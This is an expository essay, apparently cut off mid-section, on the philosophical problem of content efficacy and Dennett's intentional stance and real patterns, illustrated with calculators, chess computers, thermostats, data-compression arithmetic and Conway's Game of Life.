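# The intentional stance and real patterns as an answer to the problem of content efficacy

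## Why the content of a symbol seems to have no causal work to do

The problem of content efficacy, in the philosophy of mind, is whether the meaning of a mental state can make any difference to what that state causes. People explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, and if she had believed the sun was out, she would have left it at home. But her arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerve cells fire, and the nerve cells fire because of the chemicals and voltages around them. Meaning does not appear anywhere in that chain. Nor does it appear in the circuits of a computer, although people also describe computers as working something out or trying to win a game.

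The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) answered that beliefs and goals are patterns in what a whole system does. An observer can see these patterns by treating the system as a rational agent. On this view, meaning doesn't have to act on anything inside the system. Whether that is a good answer depends on exactly what the problem is.

Thoughts and words are about things. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains as aboutness. The term has no special connection to acting on purpose. The content of a mental state or a symbol is what it is about or represents, for instance that it is raining. Beliefs and desires both have content, but a belief is true or false depending on whether things are as it represents them, while a desire is fulfilled or thwarted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of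 Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a person's desire to eat chocolate is fulfilled if that person eats chocolate. A symbol is a physical item that has content, such as a written word, a numeral on a screen or (if some theories of the mind are right) a pattern of activity in the brain. Content efficacy is the supposed power of a state to produce effects because of what it means.

### A calculator that shows 12

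Someone presses 7, +, 5 and = on a pocket calculator, and the display shows 12. Why 12?

One answer describes the electronics. In a simple design, each number is stored as a row of four voltages. The row for 7 is low, high, high, high, and the row for 5 is low, high, low, high. The adding circuit works through the columns from the right. In the first column, the transistors combine two high voltages to give a low output and carry a high voltage to the next column. The second column combines a high, a low and the carried high, and again outputs low and carries high. The third combines three highs, outputs high and carries high. In the fourth, only the carried voltage is high, so the output is high. The resulting row is high, high, low, low, and another circuit converts it into the current that lights up a 1 and a 2. An engineer with a voltmeter could follow all of this without learning that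 the device has to do with numbers.

The other answer is that the calculator shows 12 because it is adding 7 and 5. Nearly everyone would say this, and it is useful because it lets a person who knows nothing about transistors predict the display, and it applies to calculators with quite different circuits.

The electronic answer mentions only the form of the symbols and the physics of the parts. A syntactic property is one that a symbol has by its form alone, such as the shape of a numeral or the order of highs and lows in a row of voltages. Standing for twelve and being true are semantic properties. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explained the contrast by comparing logic and arithmetic to games. In peg solitaire, all that matters is which holes have pegs in them. The colour and weight of the pegs make no difference, and one could play the same game with helicopters on a big enough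 board. A syntactic description is therefore more abstract than a physical one, but it leaves out meaning just as completely, because meaning concerns the world outside the game.

Dennett calls a device like the calculator a syntactic engine, because every step it takes depends on form and physical makeup, not on meaning. A semantic engine would be a device whose workings respect what its symbols mean. The calculator seems to be one of these too, since its sums come out right. Haugeland explains that if the rules are well chosen, getting the syntax right is enough to get the semantics right. The calculator's designers arranged its transistors so that the voltages would change in ways that match the arithmetic.

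In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block gives a reason to think that the same electronics could have had a different content. Let each numeral on the calculator stand for twice its usual number, so that "7" stands for fourteen, "5" for ten and "12" for twenty-four. Fourteen plus ten is twenty-four, so the display is still correct, and so is every other sum. (Multiplication needs a nonstandard reading of its sign, which is to multiply and then halve.) Nothing in the circuits determines whether "12" means twelve or twenty-four. Block suggests that this depends on the ties between symbols and things, such as the fact that people say "two cats" when they meet a pair of cats and not when they meet five.

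Some readings are still better than others. Haugeland imagined a machine that prints strings made of the ten digits and five arithmetical signs. The usual meanings of these fifteen marks can be shuffled among them in more than a trillion ways. On the usual reading, the machine's output is gibberish. On one reshuffling it looks like a list of equations, all of them false, and on another every equation is true. Few readings make sense of the output. So a device's workings narrow down what its symbols can mean, but they do not fix it completely.

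A belief's content seems to depend on the outside world, as the meaning of a calculator's numerals does. One could object that the calculator proves little about minds, because people give its numerals their meaning. A "%" means percent by collective arrangement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, and no such arrangement gives a belief its content. But a belief's content may depend on the outside world in another way. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and behaves like water, has a different chemical composition, "XYZ". Oscar on Earth has an exact duplicate there (ignoring the water in their bodies). Putnam argued that their word "water" refers to different substances, and Tyler Burge extended the conclusion to their thoughts. When Oscar thinks that water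 quenches thirst, his thought is about H2O and his duplicate's is about XYZ, even though their brains are doing the same thing. If Putnam and Burge are right, content depends partly on where a thinker lives and what the thinker has dealt with there.

### The puzzle in four premises

The puzzle consists of four claims, each plausible when taken alone.

1. Physical or syntactic properties fix every step by which a brain or a computer produces its behaviour.
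2. Content is not one of those properties, because it depends partly on relations to the outside world.
3. A property that does no work in producing an effect does not explain that effect.
4. What people believe and want explains what they do.

The first two claims suggest that content has no causal role. Together with the third, they imply that content explains nothing. This contradicts the fourth, because people use content to pick out the beliefs and desires they cite.

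The first premise is popular because of computers. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the idea that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the brain, compared the syntax of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines what locks the key will open. Burge objects that large parts of psychology don't use syntactic descriptions. The science of vision, for example, describes estimates of the size and distance of objects, and identifies these estimates by what they represent. Burge may well be right about the science, but his objection doesn't solve the puzzle. The premise covers physical *or* syntactic properties, and Burge doesn't identify a step in the brain that neurophysiology fails to cover.

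Those who doubt the second premise usually look for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the head and which Oscar therefore shares with his duplicate. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, separates two arguments that are often treated as one, and narrow content would escape only the first. The first argument, which is not specific to computers, is that only properties a thing has independently of its surroundings, or properties that depend wholly on these, can be causes, and that content is not among them. The second, which Figdor draws from a paradox of Block's, is that if the parts of the machine respond to a symbol's syntax and not to its meaning, then meaning does no causal work wherever it comes from, narrow content included. Figdor responds by questioning whether all the structural properties of a brain are independent of the thinker's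 environment.

The third premise draws support from cases where a thing has a property that plainly makes no difference to what it causes. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes Fred Dretske's comparison of meaning to the origin of a brick. A brick from Hoboken breaks a window, but its origin has nothing to do with why the window broke. Money is a closer parallel. A shop accepts a genuine $20 bill because of how it looks, and would accept a good forgery just as readily. Being genuine makes no difference in the single sale. It depends on the bill's history, much as a state's content depends partly on its relations to other things. Likewise, if the calculator's numerals had stood for twice their usual numbers, the same segments would have lit up.

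Colin Allen replies that the money example covers only one sale at a time. If most bills were forgeries, shops would stop taking any of them, so what each bill can buy depends on most bills being genuine. Lalor doubts that this reasoning gives most contents a causal role. Still, it shows that a property can make no difference to any single transaction and yet matter to the practice as a whole.

The first two premises also do not establish that content does no causal work, even if something else is sufficient for each step. That conclusion requires a further premise, that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for any other property. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument rests on this premise. Not everyone accepts the premise, and much of the later dispute is about it.

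The fourth premise is hard to give up. Figdor's example is Socrates, who stayed in prison because he believed that it would be unjust to break the laws of Athens and wanted to act justly. With other beliefs, he might have gone along with Crito's escape plan. Inference seems an even clearer case. Someone who thinks that P, and that P entails Q, comes to think that Q, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning the content of those thoughts. But even when content is part of an explanation, it is seldom the whole of it. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, notes that a remark moves a hearer to act when it is new or important to that hearer, and that the same remark may otherwise have no effect, though its meaning is unchanged. The fourth premise should therefore claim only that content is among the things that explain action.

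The calculator example shows how syntax and content can match, but not whether content causes anything. The calculator's designers made its syntax track the arithmetic, and evolution and learning might have done the same for the brain, which would explain why people's behaviour makes sense in light of their beliefs. Fodor argued along these lines that syntactic processes carry out mental ones, and that beliefs and desires therefore interact in ways that fit their contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on computation illustrates the doubt about whether content has any effect by comparing it to a car's shadow. The shadow moves along the road in a regular way, but the car causes that movement, and the shadow's position at one moment does not influence its position at the next.

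### What to give up

One response is to argue that content does play a causal role inside the machine. *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), for example, rejects the view that computation is purely syntactic. Lalor argues that a man's desire for charcoal briquets has its causal powers partly through the dealers and phone books that connect him to briquets. A second response is to give up content, at least in science, and explain behaviour by syntax or neurophysiology alone. The third is to reject the demand that content act on symbols.

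Dennett took the third way. He conceded, in a passage Lalor quotes, that "meanings cannot directly cause things to happen". In *Overview of My Work in Philosophy* (2010), he described brains as "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines". Evolution can design a brain that very reliably does the right thing from the point of view of meaning. On Dennett's view, no brain can do better, because no mechanism could respond to meaning itself.

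This answer is deflationary because it accepts that content exists but requires less of it. The calculator really is adding, and the woman with the umbrella really does believe that it is raining, but the contents "twelve" and "it is raining" need not act on any part of the mechanism. This answer is closer to the second response than it seems. Stephen Stich, who in 1983 recommended a psychology built on syntax alone, also granted that mental states have content, but he asked what a science would gain by mentioning it. Dennett therefore has to show that content contributes to explanations as well as that it exists.

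Explaining how content affects behaviour may be harder for Dennett than for someone who puts contentful symbols in the head. *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content* (Bernache Maldonado, 2025) raises the old worry about theories that fix a state's content by its effects. If a state has its content because of what it does, the content seems to come too late to explain what it does. Dennett's patterns are patterns in behaviour, so a version of the worry applies to him. If part of what makes it true that the woman believes it is raining is that she does things like taking her umbrella, it is unclear whether the belief can still explain why she took it.

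## The intentional stance as a method of prediction

The woman's belief is a good guide to what she will do, whether or not it explains why she does it. Anyone who knows that she has looked out of the window and hates getting wet can predict that she will take her umbrella, without knowing anything about her nervous system. Dennett's account of belief starts from the success of such predictions. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained how they work by comparing three ways to predict a chess computer's moves.

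### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose that a player has just attacked the computer's queen with a pawn and wants to know how the machine will reply.

The player could take the physical stance, which means predicting a thing from its physical state and the laws of physics. The player would have to find out the state of every component, work out how the input changes the currents inside, and trace the effects until the machine produces a move. This works in principle for anything, leaving quantum chance aside, but even the chess computers of 1971 had far too many relevant variables for anyone to track. People use the physical stance for simple cases, such as a pot left on the burner, and for breakdowns. Of the three stances, only the physical one would lead someone to predict that the computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in or is full of flood water.

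The design stance means predicting a thing by assuming that it works as designed. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its move by working through a copy of its program by hand, whatever the computer is made of. This takes much less work than predicting the move from physics, but it is riskier, since one faulty transistor can make the prediction false. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, but they would be wrong about a clock filled with liquid helium. Dennett thought that the design stance had also become impractical for predicting the best chess programs, even for the people who wrote them.

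The player can instead take the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The player asks which move would be best for the computer, given its goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information it has about the position, and concludes that it will probably move the queen or capture the pawn. This takes a few seconds, but the player now has to assume that the program is good as well as that the hardware works, and the prediction could be wrong if either assumption is false. It could also be wrong because there may be no single best move, or because the computer may find a better one than the player can. Modern chess programs play far better than any human, so they will often find a better move.

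The intentional stance is useful even when it doesn't narrow the prediction to one move. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Ruling out the rest takes little work and greatly narrows the prediction.

A person can switch between the stances at will. In Dennett's example, someone takes the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. The machine is the same throughout, so treating it as a rational agent is compatible with its being a syntactic engine.

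### From beliefs to an act

The procedure has four steps. In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right.

1. Treat the mouse as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can perceive. It can see both holes, so it ought to believe that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right.
3. Work out what it ought to want. A mouse needs food and needs to stay away from cats, so it ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat.
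4. Predict that it will do what is reasonable in light of those beliefs and desires. It will go right.

An observer must assume rationality to predict behavior from beliefs. A mouse might believe that there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there is, and still go left because it failed to put the two beliefs together. Unless the observer assumes that the mouse will draw the obvious conclusion, its beliefs don't rule out anything it might do.

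The rule for beliefs is to attribute to a creature all the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. Dennett, for example, doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room because it doesn't interest him, although he could easily find out. The rule gives people slightly too many beliefs, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett treats a false belief as an exception that needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who falsely believes a snake is on the barstool also believes, truly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake.

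The observer attributes desires by starting with uncontroversial ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adding desires for whatever the creature believes is a means to these. Very specific desires are hard to attribute to anything that can't talk. For example, nobody could tell from a diner's silent behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

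Dennett accepts that this reasoning is circular when applied to a single act. An observer who sees a man standing under a tree must assume that he wants to stay dry to infer that he believes it is raining, and must assume that he believes the tree will shelter him to infer that he wants to stay dry. Dennett thinks that an observer can break the circle over the long run, because a creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed all limit which beliefs and desires it could have.

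When a prediction of someone's behavior fails, people first look for something the person didn't know (he must not have heard, or he doesn't speak English), then reconsider what the person wants, and only after that doubt the person's rationality.

### Lecterns and thermostats

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He added that this doesn't imply that the system really has any. Ten years later he redefined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and made the stronger claim that being such a system is all there is to being a believer. On this view, to believe that it is raining is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

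This definition seems to let in too much. Dennett himself described clams as unwilling to relax their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and apple trees as cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also raised the case of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so if one correct prediction is enough to make something a believer, everything is a believer.

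Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power here. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett chose its belief and desire to fit. With a mouse or a chess computer, the observer attributes beliefs and desires first and then finds out something new. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, defended this answer against the philosopher Mark Richard by stressing the word "voluminously". A single success counts for little, but an observer can generate any number of new predictions about a person just by asking what would be reasonable, and the great majority come true.

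The thermostat is harder to exclude, because someone who doesn't know how it works learns something by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. What unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat would fail this test if one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that the test doesn't draw a sharp line, because theorists can disagree about whether a concept such as food-getting unifies some behaviour or is just a convenient name for a list of separate reflexes.

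Dennett prefers to count the thermostat as a believer, though one that believes very little. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, much as the calculator's numerals could stand for twice their usual numbers. So its states are hardly about heat. Engineers could give it a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and its states would be more definitely about the temperature of a room. On this view, people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous.

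### The Martian physicists

The answer to the lectern problem is that the stance adds nothing to what people already know about lecterns, but a sufficiently good physicist might not need it for people either. Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett. Suppose that Martians could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and predict days in advance which figures will appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. Human beings would then seem to be believers only from the point of view of observers who cannot make such calculations.

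Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. Suppose they predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. He could have dialled with the other hand or used different words, or another broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett compares the Martians to someone who doesn't realise that other devices would work equally well in a spark plug's socket, and so hasn't understood the engine. Likewise, Martians who don't see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares have failed to see a pattern.

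He then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She calls the other person "dear", asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of events, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who cannot see how anyone who knew nothing about the junction could know that the person who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

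Dennett noticed a flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the human, so it must already think of at least one human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett thought intelligent beings could not avoid the stance entirely, because they have to take it towards themselves and anyone they hope to learn from. An audience member in Oxford pointed out another problem. If the Martian's calculations cover the human as well, the human's prediction won't surprise it. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that this lump of matter produced a true sentence about the car from so little information about it.

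How much the Martians miss depends on what else they can calculate. If they can predict the broker's actual telephone call, they can presumably also calculate that the market would have reacted the same way had he used his other hand. With enough time, they could list every physical arrangement that amounts to ordering 500 shares. In 1994 Dennett granted that, for any claim about beliefs, some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would predict just as much. He replied that the same is true of "herbivore" and "haemoglobin", and that this doesn't make herbivores any less real. The Martians' list would let them predict every individual order, but it wouldn't explain why these arrangements belong together, a point Dennett later developed in a story about two black boxes. His case therefore depends less on the Martians' surprise than on whether such a grouping is a real feature of the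 world.

### Why the stance works on a syntactic engine

Dennett attributes the success of these predictions to design, as with the calculator. Engineers built the thermostat to do what it "ought" to do, and natural selection shaped human beings and other animals to do what they "ought" to do.

He illustrated this by imagining a trip to a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and react to events but are otherwise nothing like human beings. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, visitors can expect them to respond suitably to the more common dangers and opportunities around them. Once the visitors have some idea of what these are, they can start attributing beliefs and desires to the creatures without knowing anything about what is inside them.

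The intentional stance requires no knowledge of a system's internal workings, which is its great advantage and also its main weakness as an explanation. Dennett would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, and he would expect the same of any Martians who understood the question. Because the prediction doesn't depend on how mathematicians' brains work, its success is no evidence for any theory of how they work. Dennett describes such predictions as taking out a loan of intelligence. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends another a message has assumed that something there can understand it. To repay the loan, the scientist has to replace that something with a mechanism that needs no understanding. In *True Believers*, Dennett admits that the evolutionary answer to why the stance works is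 true but tells us very little, because it doesn't explain how the machinery works.

Fred Dretske wanted meaning itself to play a causal role. He distinguished what triggers a process from what arranged for the trigger to have that effect. A fall in temperature triggers the heater, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the garage lights because an electrician wired it that way. Dretske argued that learning can do for an animal what the electrician did for the thermostat. If some state inside a bird occurs when a certain kind of berry is present, and eating the berries is rewarding, the bird's brain may change so that the state comes to control pecking because it indicated berries. What the state means therefore helps to cause the arrangement, even though the meaning doesn't trigger the pecking. Dretske gave this role to learning within an individual's lifetime, not to evolution.

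Dennett doubted that learning is special in this way. In his *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), written for a collection of essays on Dretske, "harmony" is the match between what a state means and what its physical properties make it do. He later cited the essay to support the view that evolution, learning or both can give a creature mechanisms that respond suitably to new situations as well as old ones. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, he rejected what he called Dretske's "quest for a causal role for meanings" because he thought no system, human or otherwise, tracks meaning as a matter of principle, though some come closer than others, just as some bearings are closer to frictionless than others.

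Selection can't guarantee a good match either, because it only chooses among the variants that happen to arise. Some snails have a parasite that castrates them. The snails would benefit from a defence but may not evolve one, in which case they may die out, and the parasite with them, or both may carry on as they are. Human engineers have a similar limit, since they can also fail to think of the right solution. So the intentional stance should work about as well as the thing it is applied to is designed, and it should be least reliable in situations that neither evolution nor learning has prepared that thing for.

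As with the calculator, a good match doesn't settle whether content causes anything. Of the two philosophers, only Dretske claims to have found something that meaning causes.

### Believers who make mistakes

Stephen Stich argued that a method that treats people as rational fails because people are often irrational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) says that a perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which no human being does. We might explain that an astronaut sent a spacecraft into a dangerous spin because he made a mistake in a calculation or forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. These explanations are ordinary, but they make no sense for an ideally rational agent.

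Stich also thought that Dennett was wrong about how people revise failed predictions. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich doesn't first suppose that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is trying to cheat. He supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. What people fail to infer also affects whether we blame them. Stich imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who fails to prevent an explosion although his data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning. Nobody could have derived the equation at the time, because the necessary theorem was first proved six months later. This excuses Oscar, but only if he didn't believe everything that his data entailed.

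In 1971 Dennett had said that when people contradict themselves there is no coherent description of them in terms of beliefs, and that anyone who wants to predict their errors should move to the design stance. He compared building a permitted level of error into the concept of belief to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal as long as it contains no more than three illegal moves. The comparison shows that people can fall short of a standard without changing it, but not that it is incoherent to say the boy mistakenly believes he has given the right change.

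Dennett's later position is more flexible. In *True Believers* he tells the observer to start from perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. In another passage from that period, which Stich quotes, he concedes that people also rely on a great deal of experience of how others think, but says that this experience is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". In *Get Real* he describes belief as an ideal that every actual believer only approximates. He compares this to asking how badly an FM tuner can work before it stops being an FM tuner. When someone's beliefs are badly confused, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and in Dennett's view this is no more troubling than the lack of a sharp boundary between two species of gull.

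This reply handles the lemonade stand fairly well. The boy is trying to give the right change, will probably be off by a few cents rather than ten dollars, and will correct himself if someone shows him the sum. A customer can predict all of this by treating him as mostly rational, but the customer knows to expect a mistake in subtraction from experience with children, not from the ideal of rationality. Some of the stance's success with people therefore depends on knowing what people are like. Dennett tried to limit this concession by saying that any rigorous theory of people's lapses would turn out to be a theory from the design or physical stance. Stich pointed out that psychologists already study errors in reasoning and describe them in terms of beliefs.

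Stich also attacked the appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. A defender of Dennett could say that the animal doesn't believe the other berries are poisonous but is unsure and avoids them as a precaution, which is rational. But an observer would need to know a lot about the animal and its surroundings to choose between these descriptions, and the stance was supposed to be useful to people without that knowledge.

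Stich himself proposed that people interpret others by comparison with themselves. On his account, to say what someone believes is to say that the person is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert the same thing. This explains why familiar mistakes are easy to describe and bizarre ones are not, which an ideal of perfect rationality doesn't explain. The comparison is less useful on Dennett's distant planet, where the inhabitants may be too unlike human beings. A visitor there could still begin to interpret them by asking what they need and what they can perceive.

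## When a pattern counts as real

Dennett told Nozick that Martians who tracked only particles would miss a pattern that is really there. But people also see faces in clouds and their futures in horoscopes, so he needed a way to tell real patterns from imaginary ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a criterion from the mathematics of data compression. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. He tried this criterion on printed dots before applying it to beliefs, hoping to show that a mild realism is right about some simple patterns and so could be right about minds.

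### Bars of black dots

Dennett uses six small pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars. It also flipped some dots at random, far more in some frames than in others. Nobody can see the bars in the frame with the most flipped dots.

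Suppose someone wants to send a frame to a person who can't see it. The sender could go through the dots in order and say whether each is black or white. This list, called the bit map, takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits, and works for any frame. If the bars are perfect, the sender can instead state the rule, which is much shorter. If a few dots are wrong, the sender can state the rule and list the exceptions. Each exception adds about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can pick out any one of 1,024 positions.

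With 1% of the dots flipped there are nine exceptions, so the message takes about 90 bits plus the rule. With 25% flipped there are 225 exceptions, and listing them takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. Dennett described one of his 25% frames this way, as bars with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on, but that description doesn't save any bits.

The frame passes his test anyway, because a better description exists. The sender and receiver can agree in advance on a numbered list of all the ways to choose 225 dots out of 900. The sender then sends the number of the matching entry, which takes about 730 bits. In general, if a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits for the exceptions, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

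| Dots flipped | Listing each exception | Efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% (90 dots) | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% (225 dots) | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% (450 dots) | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Neither column includes the cost of the rule. At 50% the bars save nothing, and the rule only makes the message longer.

A pattern can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse illustrated this with six increasingly noisy images of 65 kilobytes each. According to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, they compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

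Dennett's test counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone has found it, and this matters even for his own frames. He made the noise with a computer's random number generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Anyone who had the program and its starting number could presumably reproduce the noisiest frame from a short message. That frame therefore has a real pattern by Dennett's test, though the pattern isn't the bars and nobody could see it. No general method can rule out such hidden patterns. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is its Kolmogorov complexity, and Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that no procedure can compute it for all data. Producing a short description proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one does little to show that there is none.

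### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bars and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich, perhaps richer than Brown, because his method is so easy that he can make more bets.

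Dennett thinks both patterns are real. If Jones is wrong about a quarter of the dots in a 900-dot frame, listing his exceptions takes about 730 bits, while listing Brown's takes about 258. Brown's whole description is therefore shorter unless his rule is more than about 470 bits longer than Jones's. In such cases, statisticians can apply the principle of minimum description length, adding the length of each model to the number of bits needed to list its errors and choosing the model with the lowest total.

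Gładziejewski illustrates the principle with the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state (ignoring the instruction to repeat) and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12 if each error counts as one bit. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. Gładziejewski prefers the second model, but its two errors both fall on the last digit of the repeated block. Someone who noticed this would be making the sort of discovery Brown made, and could repeat "01101110" instead to get the whole string right in 8 bits.

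For Dennett, a description can pick out a real pattern without being the shortest one. How much error to accept depends on how quickly a creature can spot the pattern, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much effort it can spare. Evolution has already fixed many of these choices. An insect-eating bird tracks single insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics in place of Einstein's, or assume that everyone in a market is perfectly rational.

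This gives Dennett a better answer to Stich than he had in 1971. Someone who treats the boy at the lemonade stand as rational is in Jones's position, and his mistakes in subtraction are noise. A psychologist who studies how children get sums wrong is in Brown's. The psychologist's pattern is more accurate, but the simpler one is still real, because it predicts much better than chance. (Two rival accounts of one person's beliefs might also both pass the test, which causes more trouble.)

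### Gliders, eaters and a chess player

The dots don't do anything, so Dennett turned to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time moves in ticks. A cell that is on stays on at the next tick if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other cells are off at the next tick. Anyone who knows the state of every cell can use this rule to work out the next state of the whole grid without error.

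Some arrangements never change, some die out and some repeat. The glider is an arrangement of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one square further down and to the right:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
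```

Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where this one will be after 400 ticks (100 squares down and 100 to the right) without applying the rule to a single cell. Cells can't move, and after eight ticks the glider shares no cell with its starting position, so only its structure persists.

Another arrangement, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. A bridge of cells forms between them and then dies of overcrowding, which takes a piece out of each. The eater repairs itself and the remains of the glider die out. Predictions about gliders and eaters are riskier than predictions about cells, because stray debris can break either pattern. Whether gliders and eaters really cause anything is a separate question.

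Enough gliders and eaters can make up a computer. The game can carry out any computation from a suitable starting arrangement, which is one reason it has become a standard test case in complexity research, according to *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026). Dennett imagines a computer built this way playing chess against itself. He bases its size on the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need on the order of 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be about three kilometres wide.

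An observer could predict what this machine will do next in several ways:

- From the cells, by applying the rule to trillions of them over hundreds of thousands of ticks. This never fails.
- From the machine states, by working out which arrangements of gliders serve as symbols and then running the program by hand. This fails if debris breaks the machine.
- From the chess, by taking the intentional stance. This takes a few seconds, but it also fails if the program plays badly.

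The saving is enormous, but it differs from the saving on the bar-code frames. The starting cells and the rule determine the state of every cell at every later tick, so they are a very short description of the machine's whole history. The chess description leaves out almost everything about the cells, so it can't replace them as a complete record. It saves information and calculation for someone who only wants to know the next move.

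The compression test fits better if the data are the moves. Suppose a position allows 32 legal moves. Naming one of them takes 5 bits. If only half a dozen are worth considering, as in Dennett's typical position, naming one of those takes about 2.6 bits. An occasional blunder takes extra bits, because the sender has to say that the move isn't on the short list. Over enough games, the bits saved will outnumber those needed to encode these exceptions and explain what makes a move good. The goal of checkmate then helps describe a real pattern in the play. But to treat the moves as data, the observer must first decide which streams of gliders count as which moves, and the test as Dennett stated it doesn't include the bits needed to specify that decision.

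### Codes and observers

The length of a description also depends on its language. Dennett considered a trick in which the sender names the frames A to F and transmits one letter. He replied that the names must belong to a system that could name any frame, and that the longest names in such a system would need 900 bits.

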